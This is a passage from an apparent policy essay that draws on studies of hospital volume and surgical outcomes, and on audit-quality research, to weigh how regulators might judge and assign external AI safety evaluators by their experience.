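These ratios are still not strictly comparable, because each one measures a tester against the average on its own mix of cases. Direct standardization instead estimates how every tester would do on the same set of cases. With 50 hard and 50 easy cases, the specialist would miss 22.5% of the faults and the occasional tester 30%. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, recommend this method for Medicare's public hospital ratings. They found that the ratio method did not adequately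 correct for differences between patients and made low-volume hospitals look safer than they were. Direct standardization is harder to use for AI evaluators, because it requires an estimate of how each one does on every kind of case, and most have handled only a few cases of any kind.

Neither method can correct for something that nobody recorded. Most large surgical studies use administrative data, which hospitals collect mainly for billing. Williamson and colleagues note that their database lacks information on cancer stage, tumor size, laboratory results, earlier chemotherapy and nutrition. If patients at busy hospitals have smaller tumors, then even after adjustment those hospitals will look better than they are.

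Researchers can also adjust for too much. When Shen and colleagues adjusted for the treatments each patient received, such as mechanical ventilation and dialysis, the difference between busy and quiet hospitals was no longer statistically significant. Needing a ventilator is partly a sign of how ill a patient is, but providing one is also part of a hospital's care. Shen and colleagues concluded that differences in care may explain why the busy hospitals did better. The adjusted result therefore doesn't prove that volume makes no difference, because adjusting for treatment may remove the effect of better care at busy hospitals.

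### Too few cases to judge

An evaluator that has never missed a fault may have had few chances to miss one. Suppose that a tester has done ten evaluations, each of a model with a serious fault, and found all ten faults. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with this record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

A tester that misses about a quarter of all faults would still have a 5% chance of finding ten out of ten. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence, a tester would need to find 59 out of 59. METR has published fifteen evaluation reports since 2023. Even if each evaluation had involved a serious fault and METR had found them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

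Hospitals have the same problem with rare operations. Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) calculated how many operations a hospital must do before its death rate is a usable sign of quality. For coronary bypass, the minimum was 219, and 90% of hospitals had done that many. Only 2% had done enough pancreatic resections, and only 1% enough esophageal ones. Volume seems to matter most for these operations, so a hospital's own record is least informative where the choice of hospital is most important. *A Combined Measure of Procedural Volume and Outcome to Assess Hospital Quality* adds that when volume is low, a rate of bad outcomes three or five times the average may not be significantly worse than average.

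A perfect record can be a bad sign. Dimick also checked how later patients fared at hospitals that had recorded no deaths in a particular operation. In pancreatic cancer surgery, 11.2% of later patients at these hospitals died, compared with 8.7% at other hospitals, MDedge reported. The hospitals with previously perfect records had simply done fewer operations.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each provider's rate toward the average and pulls hardest on the rates with the least data behind them:

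adjusted rate = *r* × own rate + (1 − *r*) × average rate

Here *r* is the reliability of the provider's own rate, on a scale from 0 (all luck) to 1 (no luck). It rises with the number of cases and the size of the true differences between providers. Dimick and colleagues give the example of a hospital where two of ten patients died after pancreatic surgery, while the national average was 5%. With a reliability of 0.15, the hospital's rate shrinks from 20% to about 7%.

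Dimick and colleagues then tested whether shrinkage helps to predict which hospitals will do well. They first ranked hospitals for pancreatic surgery by their raw death rates in 2003 and 2004. Of the 428 hospitals in the best fifth, 403 had recorded no deaths, but 7.6% of patients at these 428 hospitals died over the next two years. When the hospitals were ranked by their shrunken rates instead, the best fifth had a later death rate of 2.7%. Shrinkage was no better than raw rates at identifying the worst hospitals, and it made little difference in bypass surgery, where most hospitals had plenty of cases.

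By the same formula, a short record is weak evidence of an AI evaluator's skill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that evaluators miss 20% of faults on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in their true miss rates. A record of ten faults then has a reliability of about 0.14, so finding all ten lowers an evaluator's estimated miss rate only from 20% to 17%. Finding all 100 of 100 faults would lower it to 8%.

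### Small providers may not be average

Shrinkage toward the overall average treats a provider as average until it has enough cases to show otherwise, which is questionable when low-volume providers tend to do worse. Medicare's hospital ratings use this kind of shrinkage, and George and colleagues call the resulting finding that small hospitals have average risk "a mistake." Although one small hospital has too few patients to show that the estimate is wrong, all the small hospitals together have plenty. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) had already found, using the records of 208,157 heart attack patients, that the ratings significantly underestimated deaths at small hospitals.

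*Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) measured the distortion in heart valve replacements. As a group, hospitals with fewer than 25 cases had 1.90 times as many deaths as expected. After the standard shrinkage, their median ratio was 1.02, which made them look almost exactly average.

Glance and colleagues then shrank each hospital's rate toward the average for hospitals of similar volume, which brought the estimates much closer to the actual death rates. The standard method had given 93 of the smallest hospitals three stars out of five. The new method gave 56 of those hospitals only one or two. The two methods gave the same rating to about 90% of hospitals with 25 or more cases.

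A regulator could likewise pool the occasional AI testers and compare them as a group with the specialists, even if no occasional tester has enough cases to be judged alone. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* does this for New York State, which publishes no figures for hospitals with fewer than 30 cases of a given kind in a year. Across ten kinds of treatment, the odds of death at these small hospitals were 1.37 to 3.71 times those at larger ones, before any adjustment for differences between patients.

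Shrinking toward a volume group would give a talented new evaluator the average score of all low-volume testers until it had built up its own record. If the regulator used that score to decide who gets work, the newcomer might never build that record.

### What LaPar found

Multilevel models combine adjustment for case mix and shrinkage in one calculation. Medicare's heart attack model, as George and colleagues set it out, gives each patient a risk that depends on two things:

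log odds of death = hospital effect + patient effect

The patient effect comes from age, earlier heart attacks and other risk factors. All patients at the same hospital share the hospital effect, and the model assumes that hospital effects follow a bell curve. A hospital with few patients provides little data about its own effect, so the model estimates that effect to be near the middle of the curve.

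*Hospital procedure volume should not be used as a measure* (LaPar and colleagues, 2012), the American study mentioned earlier, used a multilevel model and found no significant link between volume and death in four operations. It also replaced the usual low- and high-volume groups, whose boundaries are arbitrary, with a flexible curve called a spline. MDedge's *Hospital Volume Not Equal to Quality* reports that the study found no volume at which risk changed sharply. In all four operations, volume had a weaker statistical association with death than any other factor in the model. Age, kidney failure, malnutrition and whether the operation was planned were all strong predictors.

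The study is only weak evidence that volume makes no difference. Its 4,764 esophageal operations were a national estimate based on a sample of about a fifth of hospitals. That implies roughly 950 actual operations and 55 deaths, so few that the study could have missed a real effect. LaPar and colleagues also had no data on the cancer's stage or the surgeon's experience.

Williamson and colleagues used the same database with 14 years of records instead of one, and their model also allowed for differences between hospitals. The adjusted odds of death after pancreatic cancer surgery were 57% lower at hospitals that did more than 20 of these operations a year. They studied only planned operations and used a fixed cutoff, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, careful modeling doesn't always make the volume effect disappear.

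LaPar and Dimick debated what to do about this in The Hospitalist's *Point/Counterpoint*. LaPar argued that volume may stand in for things that matter more, such as the surgeon's experience, careful selection of patients and well-coordinated teams. He said that some low-volume hospitals have excellent results and some high-volume ones do not. Dimick replied that volume is the best available guide for rare and complex operations, because there are too few cases to judge hospitals by anything else. For common operations, he would measure results directly. Shahian and Normand (2003) had similarly argued that risk-adjusted results should supplement or replace volume standards wherever possible.

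Dimick's argument for using volume as a guide to quality when cases are few relied on differences in death rates of 10 percentage points or more, which researchers had already measured by pooling many hospitals. AI evaluators also have very few cases, but nobody has pooled their results to measure how quality varies with volume. A regulator that judged them by volume would be assuming the relationship it needs to establish.

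### The same dispute in financial auditing

Accounting researchers have debated a similar question about the Big Four, the firms that audit most large companies. Big Four clients' accounts tend to look better than those of smaller auditors' clients, but large, stable companies may have better accounts whoever audits them. Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011), in *Can Big 4 versus Non-Big 4 Differences in Audit-Quality Proxies Be Attributed to Client Characteristics?*, tried to separate the auditor's effect from the client's by comparing similar clients.

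Lawrence and colleagues used propensity-score matching. They estimated, from a company's size and other characteristics, how likely it was to hire a Big Four firm, then paired each company that hired one with a company that was about equally likely to but chose a smaller auditor. They compared the pairs on three indirect signs of audit quality, including how far managers appeared to have used accounting judgments to change reported profits. The difference between large and small auditors was no longer statistically significant on any of the three, and client size seemed to account for much of the original gap.

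DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017) disputed this in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?*. Matching requires many choices, such as which characteristics to include, how close a match must be, and whether one company can serve as the match for several others. They tried random combinations of these choices, kept those that produced well-balanced groups, and compared audit quality on four measures. Most of the combinations favored the large firms on most measures. Lawrence and colleagues' single matched sample had shown only that client differences were a possible explanation for the gap.

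Regulators should be wary of any single adjusted comparison of AI evaluators, because accounting researchers had thousands of companies to match and still disagreed. Matching also requires similar clients on both sides of the comparison. If only METR works inside a company with access close to an employee's, no other tester has a comparable case, and no statistical method can make up for that.

### What makes an AI evaluation hard

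For AI evaluators, case mix includes the model, the risk area and the testing conditions. A more capable model may have more dangerous abilities for testers to elicit, and may be better at recognizing a test. The risk area matters because a program can check whether a model broke into a practice network, but a person has to interpret signs of deception. Access and time matter too, since a team with internal documents and six weeks can follow up more leads than one with only prompts and six days. Tests with the safeguards on and off measure different things, because only tests with them on show whether the safeguards work.

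A fair comparison adjusts for conditions the developer imposed but not for choices the evaluator made. If the developer allowed only one week, the comparison should adjust for that deadline. If the evaluator had a month and stopped after a week, the short test is part of its performance, and adjusting for it would repeat the problem with the ventilators in Taiwan. Access is harder to classify, because an established evaluator may win better access through its reputation. Results adjusted for access show which tester is more skilled under equal conditions, while unadjusted results show which would probably find more faults under current arrangements. A funder looking for talent needs the adjusted results, but a developer choosing a tester for next month may care more about the unadjusted ones.

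These adjustments are possible only if evaluators report the conditions, and many do not. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models published between 2023 and early 2025, including reports by developers and by outside evaluators. All 20 described at least partly what they covered. Only seven included any information about access and resources, a category that includes the level of access, the state of the safeguards, computing power and time. None of the seven earned full marks for it.

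Among the outside evaluations, METR's report on OpenAI's o1 and the government institutes' reports on o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet disclosed some of these conditions. METR's report on a Claude model scored zero in this category, so the same organization's disclosure can vary from case to case. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic listed the important evidence METR could not discuss, which shows that evaluators can describe their limits even when much of the evidence is secret.

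Staufer and colleagues propose that every report include an "audit card," a standard summary of who did the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies they examined, only two required or recommended reporting the evaluators' access and resources. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of independent evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum levels of access, independence and transparency for third-party evaluations. If developers accept such a minimum, the conditions of different evaluations will become more alike.

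Case difficulty is easier to control for when comparing AI evaluators than when comparing surgeons, who can't perform the same first operation on the same patient. A developer can give two evaluators the same model with the same access, safeguards and deadline, so both face the same difficulty and nobody has to estimate it.

Public results rarely allow even a rough version of this comparison. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 reported results, mostly from standardized benchmarks, and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. These differences are hard to attribute to either skill or test conditions, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed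 to repeat the test.

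## Separate practice from referral

Even a fair comparison between busy and occasional providers can't show why the busy ones do better. They may have improved through practice, which economists call learning by doing, or they may have attracted more cases because they were good from the start. *Causality, Learning and Forgetting in Surgery* (Gowrisankaran, Ho and Town, 2006) attributes the name for this reverse explanation, "selective referral", to a 1987 paper by Luft, Hunt and Maerki.

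The Incidental Economist's *Does practice make perfect?* quotes a review by the health researchers Barker, Rosenthal and Cram, which notes that the 1979 study by Luft and colleagues had already raised the possibility that good results cause high volume. A year later, Luft found signs that results affected volume more than volume affected results. A 1988 study found strong effects in both directions, and a 1990 study found that better hospitals drew more patients even before anyone published figures on quality.

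### Why the cause matters

Suppose that 10% of patients die after an operation at a small hospital and 5% of equally ill patients die after the same operation at a large one. Moving 100 patients from the small hospital to the large one should prevent about five deaths, however the large hospital became better, provided that the extra patients don't make its care worse.

Suppose a health authority merges two small hospitals, each with a 10% death rate. If practice lowers death rates, the merged hospital's rate should fall as its staff do more operations. If selective referral accounts for the whole gap between small and large hospitals, 10% of patients will still die, and some of them will have traveled farther. A minimum volume standard carries the same risk, because a mediocre hospital could meet it by recruiting more patients without becoming safer. Barker and colleagues warn that concentrating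 care could even make results worse if the wrong hospitals expand.

A patient choosing among existing hospitals doesn't need to settle this question, because volume is a useful clue to quality whatever the reason for the link. Luft wrote in 2003 that, if he were hurt in a city he didn't know, he would not want the ambulance to take him to a low-volume hospital. But a regulator who plans to change the volumes needs to know how the change will affect quality.

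There is good evidence that sending patients to better hospitals reduces deaths. In *Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?*, Chandra, Dalton and Staiger (2023) studied hospital closures that moved large numbers of patients to hospitals with better or worse ratings. Deaths rose or fell as the ratings predicted. Ratings adjusted for patients' risk overstated the effect on deaths by only about 10%, while unadjusted ratings overstated effects by 30% to 50%, depending on the outcome.

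A funder could therefore send more work to an AI evaluator with a proven record of finding faults, even without knowing how it became good. But paying three new evaluators for steady work, in the hope that they will become good, makes sense only if practice improves evaluators.

### How a closure can separate them

To isolate the effect of practice, researchers look for an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is something that changes a hospital's volume but is unrelated to its quality. The closure of a nearby hospital is a natural candidate because its patients need another hospital, however good or bad the remaining one is.

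Imagine that a closure raises the remaining hospital's volume by 40 operations a year, and that survival there rises by 2 percentage points more than at similar hospitals with no closure nearby. The effect of each extra operation is then

2 points / 40 operations = 0.05 points per operation.

This calculation is correct only if the closure affected survival through volume alone. If the closed hospital's best surgeon moved to the remaining one and raised survival there by 1 point, extra volume would account for only the other point, or 0.025 points per operation. The displaced patients could also be healthier than the remaining hospital's usual patients, which would raise its survival rate without any learning. The figure also applies only to changes in volume of about the size observed. Adding 400 operations would probably raise survival by less than 20 points, because the benefits of volume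 usually level off.

Early researchers had to use weaker instruments. Luft, Hunt and Maerki predicted a hospital's volume from its size, its medical staff, its links to a medical school and the number of appendicitis operations it did. Gowrisankaran and colleagues object that these instruments would work only if a hospital's quality in one procedure were unrelated to its quality in others. A large teaching hospital may be better at heart surgery for many reasons besides practice.

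### Swedish cancer clinics

The closest real case to the invented one is Swedish cancer surgery. In *Estimating returns to hospital volume* (2019), Avdic, Lundborg and Vikström used closures and openings of hospital cancer clinics to study more than 100,000 treatment episodes, and concluded that higher volume substantially improved survival. Their earlier working paper, *Learning-by-doing in a highly skilled profession when stakes are high* (2014), describes the method in detail. It covers operations for breast, prostate and bowel cancer between 1998 and 2007, when seven clinics closed and two of them reopened.

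The closures had political causes. In 2000, the Swedish parliament barred the regional councils that manage hospitals from running deficits. Many regions discussed closing clinics to save money, but only some did, depending on how local negotiations went. Swedish patients normally go to an assigned hospital, usually the nearest, so a good clinic had little chance to attract more. After a closure, the remaining hospitals in the region did about 20% more cancer operations.

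The model relates a patient's chance of surviving for four years to the logarithm of the hospital's annual volume:

chance of survival = *b* × ln(volume) + effects of the hospital, year, operation and patient

Because the model uses the logarithm of volume, each doubling of volume adds the same amount to survival, *b* × 0.69. In the preferred analysis *b* is 0.048, so doubling a hospital's volume raises survival by about 3.3 percentage points (95% interval about 0.9 to 5.8), from an average of 78%. The working paper gives 4.8 points because it treats a doubling as if it raised the logarithm by 1 instead of 0.69.

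A simple comparison of busy and quiet hospitals gives a *b* of 0.057, not much higher. The small difference could mean that practice explains most of the association in Sweden and referral very little, or that two kinds of referral cancel each other out in the simple comparison. Sending patients to better hospitals makes busy hospitals look good, while sending busy hospitals the sickest patients makes them look bad.

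The researchers checked several other ways in which a closure could have affected survival:

- Displaced patients might have been healthier. The preferred analysis counts them toward the hospital's volume but leaves them out when measuring survival, so it follows only people who already belonged to the remaining hospital's area. This lowered *b* slightly, from 0.055 to 0.048.
- Better surgeons might have moved in. Surgeons who transferred within the region made up only 2.4% of those at the remaining hospitals, and they earned less on average than their new colleagues. The total number of surgeons did not rise significantly.
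- The whole hospital might have improved at the same time. If so, heart surgery should have become safer too, but heart patients' survival did not change.
- Hospitals might have bought better equipment. They did not use surgical robots significantly more often after a closure.

Controlling for patients' distance from the hospital made almost no difference either. But the checks cannot exclude everything. If a hospital reorganized its cancer ward because it expected more cancer patients, without changing heart surgery, the comparison with heart patients would miss it.

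The small number of closures is a more serious limitation. The study covers more than 100,000 patients, but its result depends on what happened around a handful of clinics. When the researchers assumed every closure had the same effect on volume, the estimated benefit was slightly larger but no longer statistically significant. They got a precise result only by letting the effect differ by region.

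The benefit appeared mainly at hospitals that did few operations and was close to zero at larger ones. Patients at busier hospitals were also less likely to need another cancer operation within three years, which is consistent with surgeons making fewer mistakes. SNS's *The volume-outcome relationship in healthcare* (2019), a summary for policymakers, reports that surgeons did 25% more operations a year on average after the closures. Since the surgeons had more practice and little else seems to have changed, learning by doing is the most plausible explanation.

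### Using distance instead

Closures are rare, so most researchers use geography instead. People tend to choose a nearby hospital, so a hospital with many patients and few competitors nearby will be busy even if it is mediocre.

In *The Volume–Outcome Effect, Scale Economies, and Learning-by-Doing*, Gaynor, Seider and Vogt (2005) applied this idea to coronary bypass surgery in California. As instruments, they used the number of bypass operations and the number of hospitals offering them within a set distance. They found that higher volume did lower death rates. They estimated that if only hospitals doing at least 200 bypasses a year could offer the operation, the average death rate would fall from 2.5% to 2.05%, saving 118 lives.

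The number of rivals can depend on quality, because an excellent hospital may discourage its neighbors from offering the operation. Gowrisankaran and colleagues therefore included hospitals that could have offered bypass surgery but did not. They used records from Florida and California to predict how many patients each hospital would attract, based mainly on how far away the patients lived. They then checked whether hospitals with higher predicted volumes had fewer deaths. The table shows their estimates of the effect of a 50% increase in volume.

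| Operation | Operations per quarter at a typical patient's hospital | Relative fall in death rate | Absolute fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whipple procedure (removal of the head of the pancreas) | 2 | 20% | 2.1 points |
| Repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 8 | 9.5% | 0.5 points |
| Coronary bypass | 117 | 12% | 0.5 points |

For a typical Whipple patient's hospital, a 50% increase in volume is just one more operation every three months. The estimate for the Whipple is the largest, but its cause is the least certain. Higher volume appeared to lower mortality in bypass and aneurysm surgery, while the result for the Whipple was ambiguous. Pancreatic surgery has one of the steepest volume-outcome curves in medicine, but the method designed to explain the curve couldn't be used to determine how much of it came from practice.

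Distance has its own weakness as an instrument. Avdic and colleagues point out that American hospitals can choose where to open and what to offer, so the number of hospitals in an area may reflect the health of its residents or the quality of its existing hospitals. Hospitals with many patients nearby may also invest more in training and staff. Gowrisankaran and colleagues accept that this would undermine their estimate of learning, but argue that the results would still help to predict what happens when a policy changes a hospital's expected volume. For example, a higher expected volume might lead a hospital to hire better nurses, which would benefit patients even if its surgeons learned nothing from the extra practice.

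*Optimal surgeon and hospital volume thresholds to reduce mortality* (Chou, Hwang and Tung, 2021) studied 12,892 bypass patients in Taiwan. Before any adjustment, 13.5% died at hospitals that had done fewer than 55 bypasses the year before, compared with 6.6% at busier ones. The paper used both ordinary regression and an instrument based on the distances from a patient's home to the nearest hospital and to the nearest high-volume one. It concluded that patients at hospitals below the threshold were more likely to die. Taiwan publishes no hospital quality figures, which should limit selective referral. But patients can choose any hospital, and those at the busier ones had traveled 25 kilometers on average, compared with 15 for the others, so reputation may still have influenced their choice.

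In *What underlies the observed hospital volume-outcome relationship?*, Huguet, Joutard and colleagues (2022) studied how often surgeons removed the whole tumor in 355 French women with ovarian cancer, who were treated at 74 hospitals in 2012. A surgeon can operate at once or first shrink the tumor with chemotherapy, and doctors often disagree about which is better. Busier hospitals were more likely to use chemotherapy first. The researchers estimated that treating everyone at high-volume centers would raise the rate of complete removal by 15.5 percentage points. They estimated that if those centers only coordinated the treatment decisions, the rate would still rise by 8.3 points, more than half of that gain.

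These figures depend heavily on the model. A standard instrumental variable analysis of the same patients showed no clear effect of volume, and the researchers got their estimates only when they also modeled the choice of treatment. One of their instruments, the distance to the hospital the patient actually used, is questionable because very ill patients may travel farther to reach a specialist. Another was average local income, but richer patients may be healthier to begin with.

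Other studies found that the benefit of practice disappeared. The review quoted by The Incidental Economist describes a 1992 study in which correcting for referral removed the benefit for bypass surgery but not for some other procedures. In a 2006 study that used distance, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Barker and colleagues themselves found that specialty heart hospitals did not have lower death rates than general ones after operations to restore blood flow to the heart, and that low death rates attracted patients.

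Practice may still help even if a result loses statistical significance in this way. An instrument uses only the part of the variation in volume that it can explain, so its estimates are much less precise than those from a simple comparison. In Sweden, the standard error rose from 0.005 to 0.018. If the true effect had been half as large, the Swedish study would probably have missed it too.

### When French hospitals grew

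Another approach follows the same hospitals over time and asks whether patients do better as volume rises. *Influence of trends in hospital volume over time on patient outcomes* (Payet, Polazzi and colleagues, 2020) did this for ten procedures in France from 2010 to 2014, with 759,928 patients at 694 hospitals. For each procedure, it sorted hospitals by whether their volume was growing, shrinking or stable.

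Growth brought no clear reduction in deaths. In bowel surgery, the risk of death was 4% higher at growing hospitals than at stable ones and 8% higher at shrinking ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only two of the 40 mortality comparisons were significant, about as many as chance would produce. In pancreatic surgery, the risk of death was 39% higher at growing hospitals, whereas more practice should have lowered it. In esophageal surgery, deaths fell over time at growing hospitals compared with stable ones. That result is hard to dismiss as luck, although only 125 patients died in the whole esophageal group.

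Selective referral can't explain these results, because it would make growing hospitals look better. The study therefore challenges the idea that more volume reliably improves care. Two smaller sets of results agree with it. A study of hip fractures in Quebec found no improvement as hospitals did more operations over time, and *Variation in Annual Volume at a University Hospital Does Not Predict Mortality* reports that yearly changes in the number of pancreatic operations at one hospital did not predict deaths. But Payet and colleagues also cite two studies of trauma centers in which results improved as volume rose and worsened as it fell.

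The French and Swedish results can be reconciled, because Payet and colleagues could easily have missed a benefit of the Swedish size in the French data. If the Swedish estimate is right, a 20% increase in volume would reduce four-year deaths by only about 4%. The French figures for bowel surgery are compatible with anything from a 7% lower risk of death at growing hospitals to a 17% higher one. The two measures are not the same, since the French study counted deaths in the hospital within 30 days.

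The Swedish closures brought a sudden increase in patients without a significant increase in surgeons, so each surgeon operated more. Payet and colleagues couldn't tell whether growing hospitals had hired more surgeons, in which case each surgeon may have had no more practice than before. They also adjusted for the hospital's volume itself, which may have removed part of the effect they were looking for.

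The length of the studies and the choice of procedures could also explain some of the difference. Swedish researchers tracked survival for four years after each operation, while the whole French study lasted five years, and Payet and colleagues suggest that growth in volume may take longer than that to improve care. They also note that most of the ten procedures were long established, so many hospitals may already have learned what they could from practice. Learning would be easier to detect in new procedures, and AI evaluation is closer to a new procedure than to bowel surgery.

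Practice probably improves results, at least for providers who have done few cases. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and a regulator can't estimate it just by comparing the results of busy and quiet providers. *Does practice make perfect?*, a recent Italian study of hip fractures by Paktinat, Ugolini and Verzulli, describes the causal mechanisms as still debated.

### Assigning evaluations by lot

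AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators. OpenAI picked the four organizations in its November pilot and decided what each would examine, and Anthropic chose METR for its deepest access. Developers presumably pick METR because they think it is good, or at least well known and able to keep secrets. Its high volume is therefore partly a result of its reputation, so having both is little evidence that practice made it good. Sweden could assign patients to the nearest hospital, but no similar rule assigns developers to evaluators.

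Developers also differ from surgical patients in that they may not want the most skilled provider, because a more skilled tester is more likely to find a fault. High volume could therefore be a weaker sign of quality among AI evaluators than among hospitals.

A regulator or funder could learn more by assigning some of the work at random. Suppose six new evaluators of similar size agree to take part. In the first year, a lottery gives three of them ten evaluations each and the other three two each. In the second year, all six test the same ten models with the same access and deadline. The organizers have planted four faults in each model, so they know what the evaluators should find. Reputation can't explain a difference between the two groups, because the lottery decided who got more work. Differences in the models can't explain it either, because all six evaluators test the same ones.

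Each group would have 120 chances to find a planted fault. The trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of missed faults from 40% to 20%, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20%. Both estimates assume that evaluators' underlying miss rates vary by about 5 percentage points. They are somewhat optimistic because each group has only three evaluators, which makes chance differences between evaluators matter more. The trial could therefore reveal a large benefit of practice, but a null result would not rule out a modest one. It would also take 96 evaluations, more than half the number of outside evaluations cited in the 75 public system cards.

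The organizers would also have to keep access equal for all evaluators in the first year. If developers gave the busier evaluators better tools or more documents, those evaluators might improve for reasons other than practice. The Swedish comparison with heart surgery suggests checking whether evaluators also improve at tests they didn't do more often. If an evaluator did more hacking tests but no more biology tests, and improved equally at both, practice at hacking tests is unlikely to be the whole reason.

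A regulator that already intends to concentrate testing could stagger the change and learn from it. It might move six kinds of test to specialists, two a year in random order, and compare them with the kinds not yet moved. An immediate fall in missed faults would suggest that the specialists were already better. If their advantage then kept growing as they did more cases, practice would be the more likely cause of that growth.

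## Find out whose experience counts and how long it lasts

If practice does improve evaluators, a minimum-volume rule has to specify who needs the practice, at what kind of work, and how recently. Counting every evaluation an organization has ever done would credit it with experience even if everyone who did the work had left. Counting each person's evaluations instead would ignore the colleagues and software they relied on. Health researchers have studied both problems, mostly in surgeons and ambulance crews.

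### The surgeon or the hospital

Busy hospitals tend to have busy surgeons, so comparing hospitals can't show whether the hospital's experience or the surgeon's matters. *Surgeon volume and operative mortality in the United States* (2003) separates the two effects, using the records of 474,108 Medicare patients who had one of eight operations in 1998 or 1999. The researchers measured how strongly deaths depended on the hospital's volume, then calculated how much of that effect the surgeon's volume accounted for.

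| Operation | Share of the hospital effect that surgeon volume accounts for |
|---|---|
| Aortic valve replacement | 100% |
| Planned repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 57% |
| Pancreatic resection | 55% |
| Coronary bypass | 49% |
| Removal of the esophagus | 46% |
| Removal of the bladder | 39% |
| Lung resection | 24% |

In valve surgery, the hospital's volume doesn't help predict a patient's risk of dying once the surgeon's volume is known. In lung surgery, three-quarters of the effect of hospital volume remains after accounting for the surgeon's, and it presumably comes from the nurses, the intensive care unit and the rest of the hospital. The surgeon's volume also matters more in some operations than in others. Compared with patients of high-volume surgeons, patients of low-volume surgeons had 3.6 times the odds of dying after pancreatic surgery, but only 1.24 times the odds after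 lung surgery.

For most of the operations, patients of low-volume surgeons died more often, even at high-volume hospitals. A minimum volume for hospitals alone would not prevent this, because a surgeon who rarely did an operation could still do it at a hospital where other surgeons did enough to meet the minimum.

Good surgeons may attract patients just as good hospitals do, so these shares don't prove that surgeons learn from practice. *Forgetting‐by‐not‐doing* (Facchini, 2022) largely avoided this problem by studying Caesarean sections at an Italian hospital where patients could not choose their doctor. Surgeons who had recently done more of these operations got better results in emergency cases.

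Hospitals also differ in how much they gain from volume. In *Volume creates value*, Svarts, Thorell and Engwall (2022) studied 52,703 weight-loss operations at 51 Swedish hospitals. On average, doing 100 more operations a year was associated with a 17-minute reduction in operating time, from a mean of 69 minutes, but the effect was very strong at some hospitals and negligible at others. Svarts and colleagues suggest that staff turnover, education and working methods may explain the difference. Two organizations with the same volume may therefore have learned very different amounts.

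### Practice at what kind of work

A hospital that rarely does one operation may do many others that are just as demanding. Urbach and Baxter (2004), in *Does it matter what a hospital is “high volume” for?*, tested whether that other experience helps, using records of 31,632 patients in Ontario who had one of five major operations. For each operation, they compared deaths at hospitals that did it often with deaths at hospitals that did it rarely. They then repeated the comparison using the hospitals' volumes of the other four operations.

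The odds of dying after a Whipple procedure were 24% lower at hospitals that did many Whipples and 64% lower at hospitals that did many lung operations. Lung surgery is probably not the better preparation, since only 66 of the 686 Whipple patients died and the two estimates' margins of error overlap. But these figures make it hard to argue that only experience with Whipples counts.

The pattern was similar for esophageal surgery. The odds of dying after it were 40% lower at hospitals that did many of these operations and 36% lower at hospitals that did many bowel cancer operations, although neither result was statistically significant. Hospital volumes of the two operations were only weakly correlated, so the similarity can't be just because the same hospitals did many of both. In aneurysm repair, by contrast, a high volume of lung surgery predicted survival about as well as a high volume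 of aneurysm repair did, but volumes of the other three operations had no clear effect.

Urbach and Baxter think hospitals that do a lot of complex surgery share useful features, such as intensive care units with full-time specialists. They suggest either moving all complex operations to large hospitals or giving smaller hospitals more resources. If a large hospital's advantage comes from its intensive care unit, building one at a smaller hospital could help patients without moving them.

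Experience with the same task matters more when the task is new. Kc and Staats (2012), in *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations in the decade after bypass surgery on a beating heart was introduced. Conventional bypass surgery stops the heart, so the new method required extra dexterity. Practice at the new operation improved a surgeon's results more than practice at related ones did. Specializing may also help with established operations. *Surgeon specialization and operative mortality in United States* (2016) examined Medicare patients who had one of eight common procedures. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Surgical specialty can mean the difference between life and death*, how much a surgeon specialized in a procedure may have predicted deaths better than the number of times the surgeon had done it.

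These findings are compatible with the Canadian ones, which concern hospitals. A surgeon may need practice at the particular operation, while the hospital benefits from any work that keeps its intensive care staff busy. Similarly, an AI evaluation organization may learn to run secure computers and manage large experiments from any kind of testing, even if the person who looks for signs of deception needs practice at that particular task.

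### Experience that doesn't travel

Some heart surgeons in Pennsylvania work at several hospitals. They take their skill with them but leave the nurses, anesthesiologists and equipment behind. Huckman and Pisano used this to find out how much of a surgeon's performance carries over from one hospital to another, in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003) and a later version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006). They studied more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital.

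Surgeons who had done more operations at a hospital in one quarter had fewer deaths there in the next. An increase of one standard deviation lowered a patient's risk of death by 0.34 percentage points, from a typical 1.8%. A similar increase in the surgeon's operations at other hospitals lowered it by only 0.01 points, which was not statistically significant. As a stark example, Huckman and Pisano chose a surgeon who lost 0.7% of patients at his main hospital and 6.8% at another. His death rate at the second hospital was still five times as high after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

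Familiarity with the team is one explanation, and influence is another, because a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may be able to demand its best nurses. Huckman and Pisano used each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a rough measure of influence. When they controlled for it, a surgeon's volume at the hospital still mattered, but the difference between local and outside volume was no longer statistically significant. They also estimated that if every surgeon who split time between hospitals had moved to a single one, Pennsylvania would have had only about 12 fewer deaths a year out of roughly 600.

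Similarly, Kc and Staats found that experience with the new heart operation carried over between hospitals less well than experience with related operations did. Surgeons who had operated more elsewhere also learned more slowly from cases at their current hospital. An evaluation organization that hires a veteran may therefore benefit from only part of the veteran's experience, especially if the work is new.

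### How fast experience fades

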